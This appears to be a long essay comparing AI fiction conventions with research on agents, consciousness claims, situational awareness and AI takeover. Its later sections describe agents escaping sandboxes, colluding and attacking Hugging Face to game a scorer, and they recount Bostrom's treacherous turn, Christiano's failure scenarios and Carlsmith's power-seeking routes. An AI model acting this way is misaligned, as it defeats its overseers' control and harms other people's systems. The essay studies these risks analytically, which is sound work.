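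Finding people who write without help from language models has become harder since 2019. Beguš cites a 2023 finding by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West that between a third and a half of Mechanical Turk workers were using language models for their tasks. A new baseline would need supervised writers or stories from before chatbots were available. The stories should also be similar in length, since a longer one has more room for a rescue. In Beguš's study, GPT-3.5 wrote about 300 words per story and GPT-4 about 500.

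#### Rules for coding a story

Each convention needs a written rule that two strangers could apply in the same way, and the rule must allow for the convention being absent. Sermanet and colleagues had a model label the decisions of fictional robots and told it to answer "None" when a robot made no problematic decision. Rohrbacher and colleagues included a "no space" category for sentences without a setting. Without such an option, a scorer has to fit every text into some category and will find the convention everywhere.

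One of GPT-4's stories for Beguš shows why the details matter. Dr. Elara Morgan builds an artificial woman called Aria and falls in love with her. A Mr. Grayson, who works for a powerful organisation, wants the technology and threatens to expose the relationship. Morgan and Aria discover that the organisation is planning an army of obedient humanoids. They gather evidence and bring it down, saving countless lives, and the world hails Morgan as a hero. Under the definitions of the four conventions, the coding would look like this:

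| Convention | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden awakening | No | Aria is intelligent from the start |
| Robot uprising | No | The planned humanoids would obey people, and they never attack |
| Humanlike machine villain | No | The villain is a man |
| Lone-hero rescue | Unclear | Two characters stop the plot, but the world credits one |

A careless scorer might see the words "army" and "humanoids" and record an uprising. The last row is hard to score even for a careful reader. Before scoring the main set, the researchers would have to decide whether a pair of heroes counts and write down the decision, then apply it to every story. Otherwise they could choose whichever reading made the result more interesting.

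The same problem affects some of Beguš's own themes. She lists loneliness among the themes found only in the stories people wrote, yet she quotes a generated story whose inventor is "a loner" who finds comfort in his workshop. This is consistent if a theme has to be central to the plot, but without a written rule, another reader might count that story as one about loneliness.

#### How many stories are enough

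Suppose a model writes 40 stories and 12 of them (30%) contain a sudden awakening. Another 40 stories from the same model would probably give a somewhat different percentage. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a range of about 18% to 45% here.

If the true rate were 18%, the lower end of the range, 40 stories would contain about 7.2 awakenings on average, with a standard deviation (the typical amount by which the number varies) of about 2.4. The observed 12 is about two standard deviations above that average, which is roughly where a result starts to look too unusual to be chance. A lower true rate would make 12 awakenings even less likely. The upper end, 45%, is found the same way, as the rate at which 12 would be about two standard deviations below the average.

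With ten times as many stories, 120 awakenings in 400, the interval would be much narrower, about 26% to 35%. Sample size matters even more when comparing models. If a second model wrote 18 awakenings in 40 stories, its rate would be 45%, compared with the first model's 30%. But with samples this small, two models with the same true rate would differ by at least 15 percentage points about one time in six, so the result would be weak evidence of any difference. The same percentages from 400 stories each would be strong evidence.

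These figures also assume that the stories are independent, so the uncertainty would be larger if a model wrote all 40 in a single conversation. Adding more stories can't correct the bias from a prompt. Ten thousand love stories would give a very precise estimate only for love stories.

#### Do the coders agree?

Two people should score the same stories separately, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. Suppose they score 200 stories for awakenings. Each of them marks 60 stories as having one, and they give the same answer for 170 of the 200:

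| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 45 | 15 |
| **First coder: no** | 15 | 125 |

Some of the 85% agreement would be expected by chance. If each coder had marked 60 stories at random, they would have agreed on about 116, with both saying yes to about 18 and both saying no to about 98. Cohen's kappa measures only the agreement beyond that level. The coders agreed on 54 more stories than expected by chance, out of a possible 84, so kappa is 54 ÷ 84, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

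Disagreements between coders can matter as much as sample size. Both coders found an awakening in 45 stories (22.5%), and at least one did in 75 (37.5%). The researchers should examine the 30 disputed stories to find which part of the rule the coders read differently, then test the corrected rule on new stories.

Kappa is especially helpful when a convention is rare. If two coders each mark four of 200 stories as containing an uprising, and only one story is on both lists, they still agree on 194 stories, or 97%, because nearly all the stories obviously have no uprising. Kappa is only about 0.23, which reflects how little they agree on which stories do have one.

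#### Checking a machine's scores

A program can score far more stories than two people can. Rohrbacher and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences with one trained classifier for English and another for German. Counting words is simpler and sometimes indicates a plot. Rettberg and Wigers found "train" among the five most common words in their American stories, many of which are called "The Last Train". But word counts can mislead. In a story one crowdworker wrote for Beguš, an android called Sarah "woke up" from standby beside her owner, who had died in the night. A search for that phrase would count this as an awakening, although Sarah had only been switched off for the night.

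Language models can follow a more detailed rule, but small error rates can still distort the count of a rare convention. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 stories contain an uprising, and that a scoring model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other stories. It would flag 18 stories correctly and 49 wrongly, and the study would report uprisings in 6.7% of the stories instead of 2%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the scorer's error rates. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of stories flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In this example, (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) gives the true 2%.

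To learn those error rates, people have to score a random sample of the same stories by hand. If uprisings are rare, a sample of 200 might contain only four, too few to measure how many the scorer misses. Stories from cued prompts can supply more, but a scorer may detect uprisings much more reliably in a thriller than in a quiet story where the machines revolt in the last paragraph. The researchers would therefore also have to read some stories in which the scorer found no uprising.

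## The sudden awakening

An awakening scene can be divided into five steps. A machine follows a routine, something happens that the routine does not explain, the machine has its first feeling, it becomes someone, and its attitude to people changes. Separating the steps makes the evidence easier to judge, because a model can write at length about a machine's feelings without describing the moment they begin.

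### A factory robot that dreams

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, printed a generated story with all five steps. Their paper proposes a way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and the story is there to show off the writing. The prompt was "Write a short story about a robot that dreams for the first time." That is a cued prompt, since it asks for a machine that suddenly does something human. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote one version after standard training and another after training with the new method:

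| Step | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Unit-7734 checks products in a factory for 847 days | The same, with power on at 06:00 and off at 22:00 |
| Anomaly | On day 848, images that serve no purpose appear in sleep mode | On day 848, it finds "unauthorized patterns" in its memory |
| First feeling | Curiosity, then hope | Anticipation, then hope |
| Becoming someone | It experiences something beyond its programming | It has learned "what it meant to be alive" |
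| Attitude to people | It wonders where the products' users will go and what they will feel | It wonders who will hold the products |

In both versions, the robot keeps doing its job perfectly and never turns against anyone. In the version from the new method, its only act of independence is to wait 0.03 seconds before entering sleep mode. This makes the story hard to score. If an awakening requires the machine to behave differently afterwards, the version from standard training barely qualifies, because only the robot's thoughts change.

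Both versions use the same name, the same 847 days and the same 99.97% accuracy, so they are better counted as one example than as two independent stories. The paper praises the "deeper emotional resonance" of the version from the new method, which also has the fuller awakening. But a hand-picked answer to a leading prompt cannot show how often models write such scenes.

### What models write about themselves

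*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) comes closest to a count of the theme. DeTure asked 115 models, in about 40 separate conversations each, what creative-writing prompt they would choose "purely for your own enjoyment". An AI classifier, aided by a keyword list, flagged about half of the chosen prompts as being about consciousness.

These are prompts rather than stories, and a prompt about consciousness need not include a machine that wakes up. Asking a model what it enjoys also raises the subject of its inner life before it chooses anything. DeTure, an independent researcher who wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude, argues that training suppresses the vocabulary of consciousness but models remain drawn to the subject. The result would look much the same if models had simply learned from human writing that asking what an AI enjoys leads to a discussion of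 its mind.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested where such self-descriptions come from. She used OLMo 2, whose developer has published its training stages. Her version had about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. She gave the finished assistant each prompt 25 times.

When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human life, with details such as jogging through a park, walking by a river or waking to birdsong. When she asked for a diary entry by a fictional AI, 12 of the 25 had AI content. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%, but the difference between the two prompts is far too large to be chance. The model could write as an AI, but rarely did unless the prompt asked for a fictional one.

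Its answers about consciousness also depended on the wording:

| Prompt | Claims consciousness | Denies it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same question, with one word and no hedging allowed | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |

After the first stage of post-training, the model claimed to be conscious in only three of 25 answers when told to ignore its guidelines. Later training made that claim more common. This history suggests that the model had not been hiding a self behind its rules, as a machine in an awakening story would, though the last row alone might give that impression.

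The denials also have a traceable origin. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large text collection like the one OLMo 2 first learned from, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues used for post-training. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim.

Fiction matters most before post-training, when the model has learned how machines in stories talk about themselves but has not yet learned to answer as an AI. Šekrst sampled many versions of the base model and found 765 passages in which an AI spoke about itself in the first person. Of these, 74% came from prompts that asked the model to continue a story about a chatbot.

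Larger assistants may differ, and Šekrst notes that nobody had tested whether they would write a diary as an AI without being told to. Their answers to the direct question can be just as firm. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) quotes an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, collected in March or April 2026, that begins "The short answer? No."

### Agents discussing their own minds

A much larger body of machine-written text about consciousness appeared on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026. The posts come from AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act without a person approving each step. People are only supposed to watch. Within days, screenshots of agents debating whether they were conscious had spread across ordinary social media.

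*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,136 English posts from the site's first days. A program sorted the titles into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers labelled and combined into six themes. Consciousness and identity was the largest theme, with 32,759 posts, or 30.87%. Building and repairing software came next at 21.99%, followed by crypto trading and other market activity at 18.02%. One agent wrote that it wakes up every morning with no memories and has to read its diary to learn who it is. Another wrote "I chose who to become" after taking a new name.

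The theme that accounts for 30.87% of the posts covers any discussion of an agent's memory, autonomy or identity, so not all of those posts describe an awakening. The researchers also labelled clusters from keywords and sample posts instead of reading all 32,759 posts. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) covered 23 days, used different categories, and found that 21.3% of posts were on topics about the agents themselves, including their capabilities as well as their identity.

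Neither percentage measures what models write when left alone, because of three other influences on the posts.

People set up the agents on Moltbook and can tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw in the site let people post as any agent.

Ning Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. His measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a value of about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.44. He treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values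 above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. He also traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. A faulty internet connection could also make an agent post irregularly, which is a weakness of the method. But a 44-hour shutdown of the site provided some support for it. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and the agents with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

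An autonomous agent still works from instructions that somebody wrote. Dube and colleagues inspected the software that most Moltbook agents use and found that it places a file called SOUL.md near the start of the text the model reads before each post. The file includes the line "You're becoming someone" and describes the agent as waking up fresh each session, with only its files for memory. The agent that wrote about waking every morning with no memories could have been paraphrasing this file.

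Dube and colleagues examined one agent in detail and found that files and instructions like these took up about 25,300 tokens. A typical post from another agent is about 200 tokens long, less than 1% of that. They argue that this explains why agents write so much about themselves, and they propose shortening the file to see whether such posts become rarer. No one has run this test yet, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

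Agents also read one another's posts, so one popular post about waking up could inspire thousands of imitations. The evidence on how much this happens is mixed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that earn upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents did not respond meaningfully to such feedback or become more alike by interacting directly.

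*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 agents for longer and found that their writing grew slightly more similar over the weeks. This is only weak evidence of imitation, because agents with similar models and the same template could become more alike without copying each other. Unless an agent saves what it reads on the site, the software discards it after each session, so the agent can echo posts in one session and have no record of them in the next.

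### An awakening with a human co-author

A person's influence is easiest to follow in a single conversation. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at the *New York Times*, talked for two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot and published the whole transcript. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) read it as literary scholars and show how Roose and the chatbot built a conscious character together.

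The chatbot began routinely, formally introducing itself as part of a search engine. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it would like to have. After four questions of this kind, its style became childlike and emotional, and it wondered how the northern lights would make it feel. Roose asked who had trained it, and it answered Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples. When he asked whether those were their real names, it wrote that its trainers were hiding their identities from it and asked him whether that was fair.

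Roose then suggested that the trainers were probably afraid the chatbot would become too powerful and betray them. It agreed and listed ways it could harm people. Later it asked whether he trusted and liked it, and he said he did. It answered, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you!"

By this point the conversation had all five steps of an awakening, and Roose had supplied or encouraged several of them. He introduced the idea of feelings, the suspicion about the names and the fear of betrayal. On the role-play account of chatbots, each of his messages made a conscious machine a more plausible continuation. We can't prove from the transcript that his questions caused each change, because nobody reran the conversation with different ones. He also wasn't responsible for everything, since the chatbot kept returning to love even though he repeatedly tried to change the subject.

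The ending of the conversation is the part least like science fiction. Roose asked the chatbot to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, and it became a polite search assistant again. A character in a novel who had just discovered love and resentment would be unlikely to drop both feelings when someone changed the subject.

### Capability without consciousness

Technical accounts of AI risk don't need an awakening, because harm depends on what a system does. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, which it defines as lived experience. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes the related point that even extraordinary competence doesn't settle much about whether a system has experiences. Neither work is about risk, but the distinction applies to it. If Meridian shut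 every port because its designers had given it a badly chosen target, the food would rot in the ships whether or not the network felt anything.

While readers shared Moltbook posts about consciousness, the site's database was unsecured. According to a study that Ning Li cites, 2.6% of the content contained hidden instructions intended to hijack other agents. An agent that followed such an instruction could do damage without having any thoughts about its own existence.

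Safety researchers study one ability that resembles waking up, called **situational awareness**. It is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, together with its ability to use that knowledge. For example, a model may correctly identify itself as a language model or recognise that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, which would make the results misleading.

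Situational awareness comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it. In a simple test, they could show a model 200 transcripts, half from safety tests and half from real use, and ask it which are which. Guessing would be right about half the time. If three successive versions of the model scored 55%, 63% and 72%, their situational awareness would have improved gradually, without a sudden awakening in any one version.

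DeTure cites related experiments on self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could distinguish questions they were likely to answer correctly from those they were not, and Betley and colleagues found that models could describe behaviours they had learned in training. These results do not conflict with Šekrst's doubts about self-reports, because a researcher can test a model's prediction that it will get a question wrong by asking the question, but has no similar way to test its claim to be conscious.

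In an awakening scene, the AI gains self-knowledge, feelings and new wishes all at once. A real system could have one of these without the others. For example, a model could become very good at recognising tests without having any feelings about them, and a test of situational awareness would not show whether it had feelings.

### Gradual or abrupt progress

The convention may be more accurate about speed. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI capabilities will increase abruptly. If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, they could help build better systems, which would do the research even faster. A useful assistant might develop into a system far beyond its developers' control within a year.

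Google DeepMind's safety plan falls between the gradual and abrupt views. It assumes that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them. But it allows for very fast change in calendar time, because automated research could make that effort grow quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves the question open, treating both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration before 2030 as plausible.

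Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. A researcher who tracked single steps would correctly report small improvements to a system that was already good, while someone who relied on finished tasks would have good reason to say that a useless system had suddenly become reliable.

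The 2026 data on OLMo 2 show a similar contrast, although they concern how a model writes about AI, not how capable it is. Šekrst counted passages in which an AI speaks as "I" and passages that describe an AI from outside. The first-person passages appeared early in pre-training and then stopped becoming more common, even as the model learned from trillions more tokens. At the end of pre-training there were about 6 first-person passages for every 100 that described an AI from outside, compared with 195 for every 100 in the finished assistant.

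The change happened because developers trained the model on dialogues in which an assistant speaks, although it looks like a machine discovering the word "I". It may also have been more gradual than it appears, since the comparison uses only a few published stages of post-training, and each stage consists of many small adjustments.

If automated research did cause an abrupt gain in capability, the gain would probably be just as visible in measurements. Developers could track how many research tasks their systems complete without help, and how quickly that number is rising, without knowing whether the systems had begun to feel anything.

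## The robot uprising

Uprising stories usually have four parts, which together give machines a reason and a way to use their new abilities against people. The machines belong to one class, and a delivery drone sides with a loading robot because neither is human. They share a grievance, typically that people have made them servants. A signal, such as a leader's order or an awakening, starts the uprising, and open war follows.

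Not every uprising story has all four. The robots in *R.U.R.* are a class of workers with a grievance of their own. In the Meridian plot, one network controls every robot, so the robots at the ports need no grievance. Similarly, in *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet starts a nuclear war and then uses killer robots against the survivors. Anyone counting uprisings would have to decide whether one mind with many bodies counts as machines acting together. A strict rule would exclude *The Terminator*, one of the best-known examples of the convention.

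### Friendly and hostile ties

A story about a war ought to contain a lot of hostility between its characters. Nonaka and Perry (2025) measured something close to this hostility in science fiction in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*. They generated roughly 250 stories with each of four models and compared them with 168 human-written stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books.

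The prompt described each model as a professional novelist writing "a science fiction story of 10 chapters with 19 characters". The model first wrote a title and a one-sentence plot for each chapter, then a list of characters, then the chapters, at 800 words each. The prompt didn't mention AI or war, though the words "science fiction" make both more likely to appear.

Nonaka and Perry turned each story into a network of characters. They cut the story into roughly a hundred short passages and linked two characters whenever both names appeared in the same passage. A program then rated the sentiment of each passage. If the passages that two characters shared were positive on average, their tie scored +1, and otherwise it scored −1. A story with 15 positive ties and 5 negative ones would have an average tie score of (15 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

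The last column below converts the averages into the share of friendly ties in a typical story:

| Writer | Average tie | Friendly ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.659 | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.374 | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.312 | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.235 | 62% |
| Human authors | −0.061 | 47% |

Some human stories were also much friendlier than the average and others much more hostile, while each model's stories stayed closer to that model's average.

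In the human stories, two characters who shared an enemy were often enemies themselves. This was much rarer in the models' stories, where friendly ties formed the tight groups instead. Nonaka and Perry conclude that the models write about close, amiable groups who go through the plot together, which leaves little room for suspense.

That result is compatible with a robot uprising. Suppose that in a model's version of the Meridian story, Dana Holt leads 17 loyal colleagues against Meridian. If every character meets every other, there are 153 ties between humans and 18 between a human and Meridian. If all the human ties are friendly and all of Meridian's are hostile, 89% of the ties are friendly, which is more than in a typical GPT-4o story, even if robots kill people in every chapter. The robots would not appear in the character network, because the program identifies characters by name and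 the robots have none.

The method can also classify friends as enemies, because it scores the mood of a passage rather than what the characters think of each other. Two soldiers who appear together only in frightening battle scenes would have a hostile tie even if they were best friends. The results are therefore better evidence about the tone of the stories than about who is fighting whom.

In the paper's one sample story, GPT-4o's "The Astral Resonance", a starship crew investigates an ancient distress call and has to deal with a "rogue AI" that promises them knowledge. One chapter is called "The Battle for Control", but the paper prints only the opening paragraph of each chapter, and none of these describes machines rising against people. Nonaka and Perry did not count uprisings.

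The age of the human stories is another reason for caution, since older magazine fiction may be grimmer than what people write now. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) provides a partial check by pairing stories that people posted on Reddit with stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts. The generated stories were again more positive and less varied, so age alone is unlikely to explain the difference in tone.

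### Motive without a grievance

Technical accounts of an AI takeover replace the grievance with a practical reason. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful versions, an argument with six premises. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.
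2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

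Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the whole argument can be improbable even if no single step is. If each of the six premises had a 60% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all six being true would be about 5%. Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021 was also about 5%, although he reached it with different numbers. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

He explains the motive with the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. The system is misaligned and could be very harmful, but it is no threat to humanity. It becomes far more dangerous if it breaks into other computers to plan the supply better, or resists attempts to take it off the grid. It would do these things to supply town A with electricity, not because of any opinion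 about people.

The general claim is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well will tend to notice this. Carlsmith cites a simple example in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

Carlsmith answers the objection that intelligent people often show little interest in power by arguing that their interest depends on how much effort it takes to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. He treats the link between planning and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be wrong, because training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, much as most people never seriously consider murder.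 He lists this among the points where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### Takeover with or without a rebel army

AI systems would have to be on the same side to stage an uprising, but not to take over. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, and people fight one another constantly, yet chimpanzees are powerless. Many AI systems could likewise compete with each other and still leave humans with no power. Cooperation would make the danger worse, and he thinks it might come easily to copies of one system, which could share information much better than groups of people do.

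In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how machines could turn on people together without any agreement among them. He divides his account into a slow loss of control and a sudden one. In the second, which is closer to an uprising, developers train huge numbers of systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence gains by performing well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence.

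Small failures occur from time to time, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover from a larger failure. Systems that had behaved well because people could replace them lose that incentive at about the same time. Some fail, which worsens the crisis and causes others to fail. The shock sets off these failures without any signal between the systems, though from outside they might look like a planned revolt.

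Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses on why nobody would see the attack coming. In his story, early automated cars and military robots cause accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, find that it cooperates better as its intelligence grows, and release it. The AI had cooperated because it was weak, and it attacks without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this change the **treacherous turn**.

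Bostrom's account is the closest of the three to science fiction, with a single powerful machine and a sudden strike. But rebels in stories tend to announce themselves, as Meridian does on every screen, while Bostrom's AI would have good reason to keep quiet. He even imagines an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its engineers shut it down, so that they will trust a successor with similar goals more.

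Part of Bostrom's argument depends on the first serious attempt coming from a system already strong enough to win. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems may well try and fail first, and he calls these failed attempts warning shots. People could catch and correct those, and a frightening failure might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements.

A takeover could also happen without an army. Carlsmith's list of means includes hacking, stealing or earning money, paying or blackmailing people, influencing politics, and taking control of automated factories. It also includes drones, robots and biological weapons, so open war is one possibility among many. He also stresses obstacles, such as the billions of dollars a chip factory costs and the difficulty of hiding a laboratory, so a system that seeks power may well fail to get it.

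Some routes to an AI takeover would involve no fighting. In one of Christiano's examples, armies and government offices have become so automated that their leaders no longer control them. A general gives an order and the machines don't carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines, so they may already have lost.

### The argument over *The Terminator*

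People who worry about AI disagree about whether to accept comparisons with *Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast, Matthew Yglesias asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper said AI risk did not look much like the film, and that stories about robots that hate humanity and shoot everyone had damaged efforts to address the real problem.

The pseudonymous writer skluug objected to this answer in a 2022 post, *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*. The post reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet, which attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. The time travel is absurd, but that isn't what anyone means when they ask whether AI risk is like the film. skluug argues that the film is, if anything,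 too optimistic, because it gives humans a roughly fair fight.

Yglesias sides with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He thinks Skynet is a useful introduction to the problem but the android with a shotgun is a distraction. He rejects a reply he found in a BBC article, that current AI is a long way from being able to control a body, because Skynet does its worst damage with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire.

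Christiano's remarks support both sides. He opens *What failure looks like* by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overwhelms everyone. But after a Vox article used the essay to argue that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator, he commented that the essay's second half "really is more like Terminator". He thought the article had taken "influence" to mean persuasion, when he meant control over resources of every kind, with control of the military as a central example.

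The comparison is fair about the outcome, since both the film and the technical accounts can end with humans losing control for good. It is also fairer about the motive than many critics allow. It is least reliable about what people would see beforehand. Someone who expects robot soldiers might sensibly keep AI away from weapons but overlook a system that is quietly gaining money and access to computers. People who hear that the danger is nothing like the film could wrongly assume that no serious researcher expects machines to use force.

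It is harder to judge whether the comparison helps to persuade the public. skluug points to the example of asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord credits a comet's collision with Jupiter and two disaster films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, with helping to win political support for asteroid defence. But Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other catastrophic risks, and astronomers could point to a real collision as well as the films.

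### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack is a real case of machines acting together against people's wishes, so it can be compared with the convention point by point.

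OpenAI had set the agents hacking problems and kept each agent in a separate, closed environment. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 of them still found a way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent the first message on 8 July, and more than 50 others were posting within a few hours.

The agents' cooperation is the strongest support for the convention. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, describes finding large teams of agents that were supposed to have no contact, instead of the few separate escapes or the test designed for groups that Cotra had expected. One agent directed a significant part of the work on cheating, and some ended their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents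 went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The agents acted less as a class than this description suggests. About 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, so the agents were largely copies of one another with similar problems to solve. Their behavior fits Carlsmith's expectation that copies would coordinate well, and loyalty to machines in general isn't needed to explain it.

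The investigators found no shared grievance either. To learn why the agents joined the attack, they read the reasoning that the agents wrote while working. Most often, the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted the solutions to particular problems, or access that the whole group could use. Written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour, but here it fits the circumstances. A security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie noted that roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible, so an agent that kept trying had little alternative to cheating.

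The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate, mainly to get past the scorer, which they wrongly believed would fail them if it detected it. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The attack took place entirely on computers, and no part of it resembled a war for control of the world.

The incident is closer to Carlsmith's electrical grid than to *R.U.R.* The agents escaped from a closed environment, hacked, and coordinated with other AI systems without permission, all for a test score. Carlsmith lists all three actions as ways a system might seek power. The attack is good evidence that a narrow goal can lead AI systems to take access that nobody gave them. It is much weaker evidence for his fifth premise, that such behaviour could grow until humanity loses power, because the agents sought the access for a test and people discovered what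 they had done.

OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. Cotra agreed but added that it might be the last. The attack counts against Bostrom's story in one respect, because these agents misbehaved long before they were strong enough to take over. But Carlsmith had warned in 2021 that such failures could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. A more capable system can better predict which actions people will notice, and punishing a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies people can detect.

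## The humanlike machine villain

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a test score, which would be an unusual motive for a fictional villain. Meridian, the fictional network that runs the ports, has motives that readers easily recognise, because it resents having been a slave and despises its owners. Technical accounts can explain the same damage without assuming the system has any ill will. The cause matters because it determines what would prevent the harm.

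### What makes a villain humanlike

A body or a voice is the least important human feature of a machine villain, because kind machines, such as the artificial humans in Beguš's love stories, have them too. A voice also no longer distinguishes fictional machines from real ones, since people talk to AI assistants every day. Readers learn more about a character from its emotions, but loneliness or fear alone doesn't make a machine a villain.

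Resentment and pride give the machine a motive for harm. A resentful machine has to remember how people treated it and believe it deserved better, while a proud one has to compare itself with people and care about the result. Resentment also suggests a remedy, because someone could free the machine or apologise to it.

A villain's speech explaining its plan is mainly for the audience, but it makes sense for a character who wants revenge and wants the victims to know why. A system whose only goal was to finish a task would do better to keep quiet, like the AI in Bostrom's story.

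Anyone scoring generated stories should record a machine's humanlike features, such as voice and motive, separately, because a machine can have one without the other. For example, a talking robot has a voice but no human motive if it floods a town because somebody typed in the wrong river level.

### How models write villains and other characters

There is no known count of machine villains in generated stories about AI's future, but Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play villains from existing fiction. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave each model a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another model then looked for anything out of character and graded each inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

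S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the grades, M is the worst single grade and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times, with one inconsistency of grade 3 and one of grade 1, would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models already did worse with characters who were selfish but not villains. The gap between paragons and villains is modest. Making a character's worst inconsistency one grade more severe would lower the score by about the same amount, 0.6 points.

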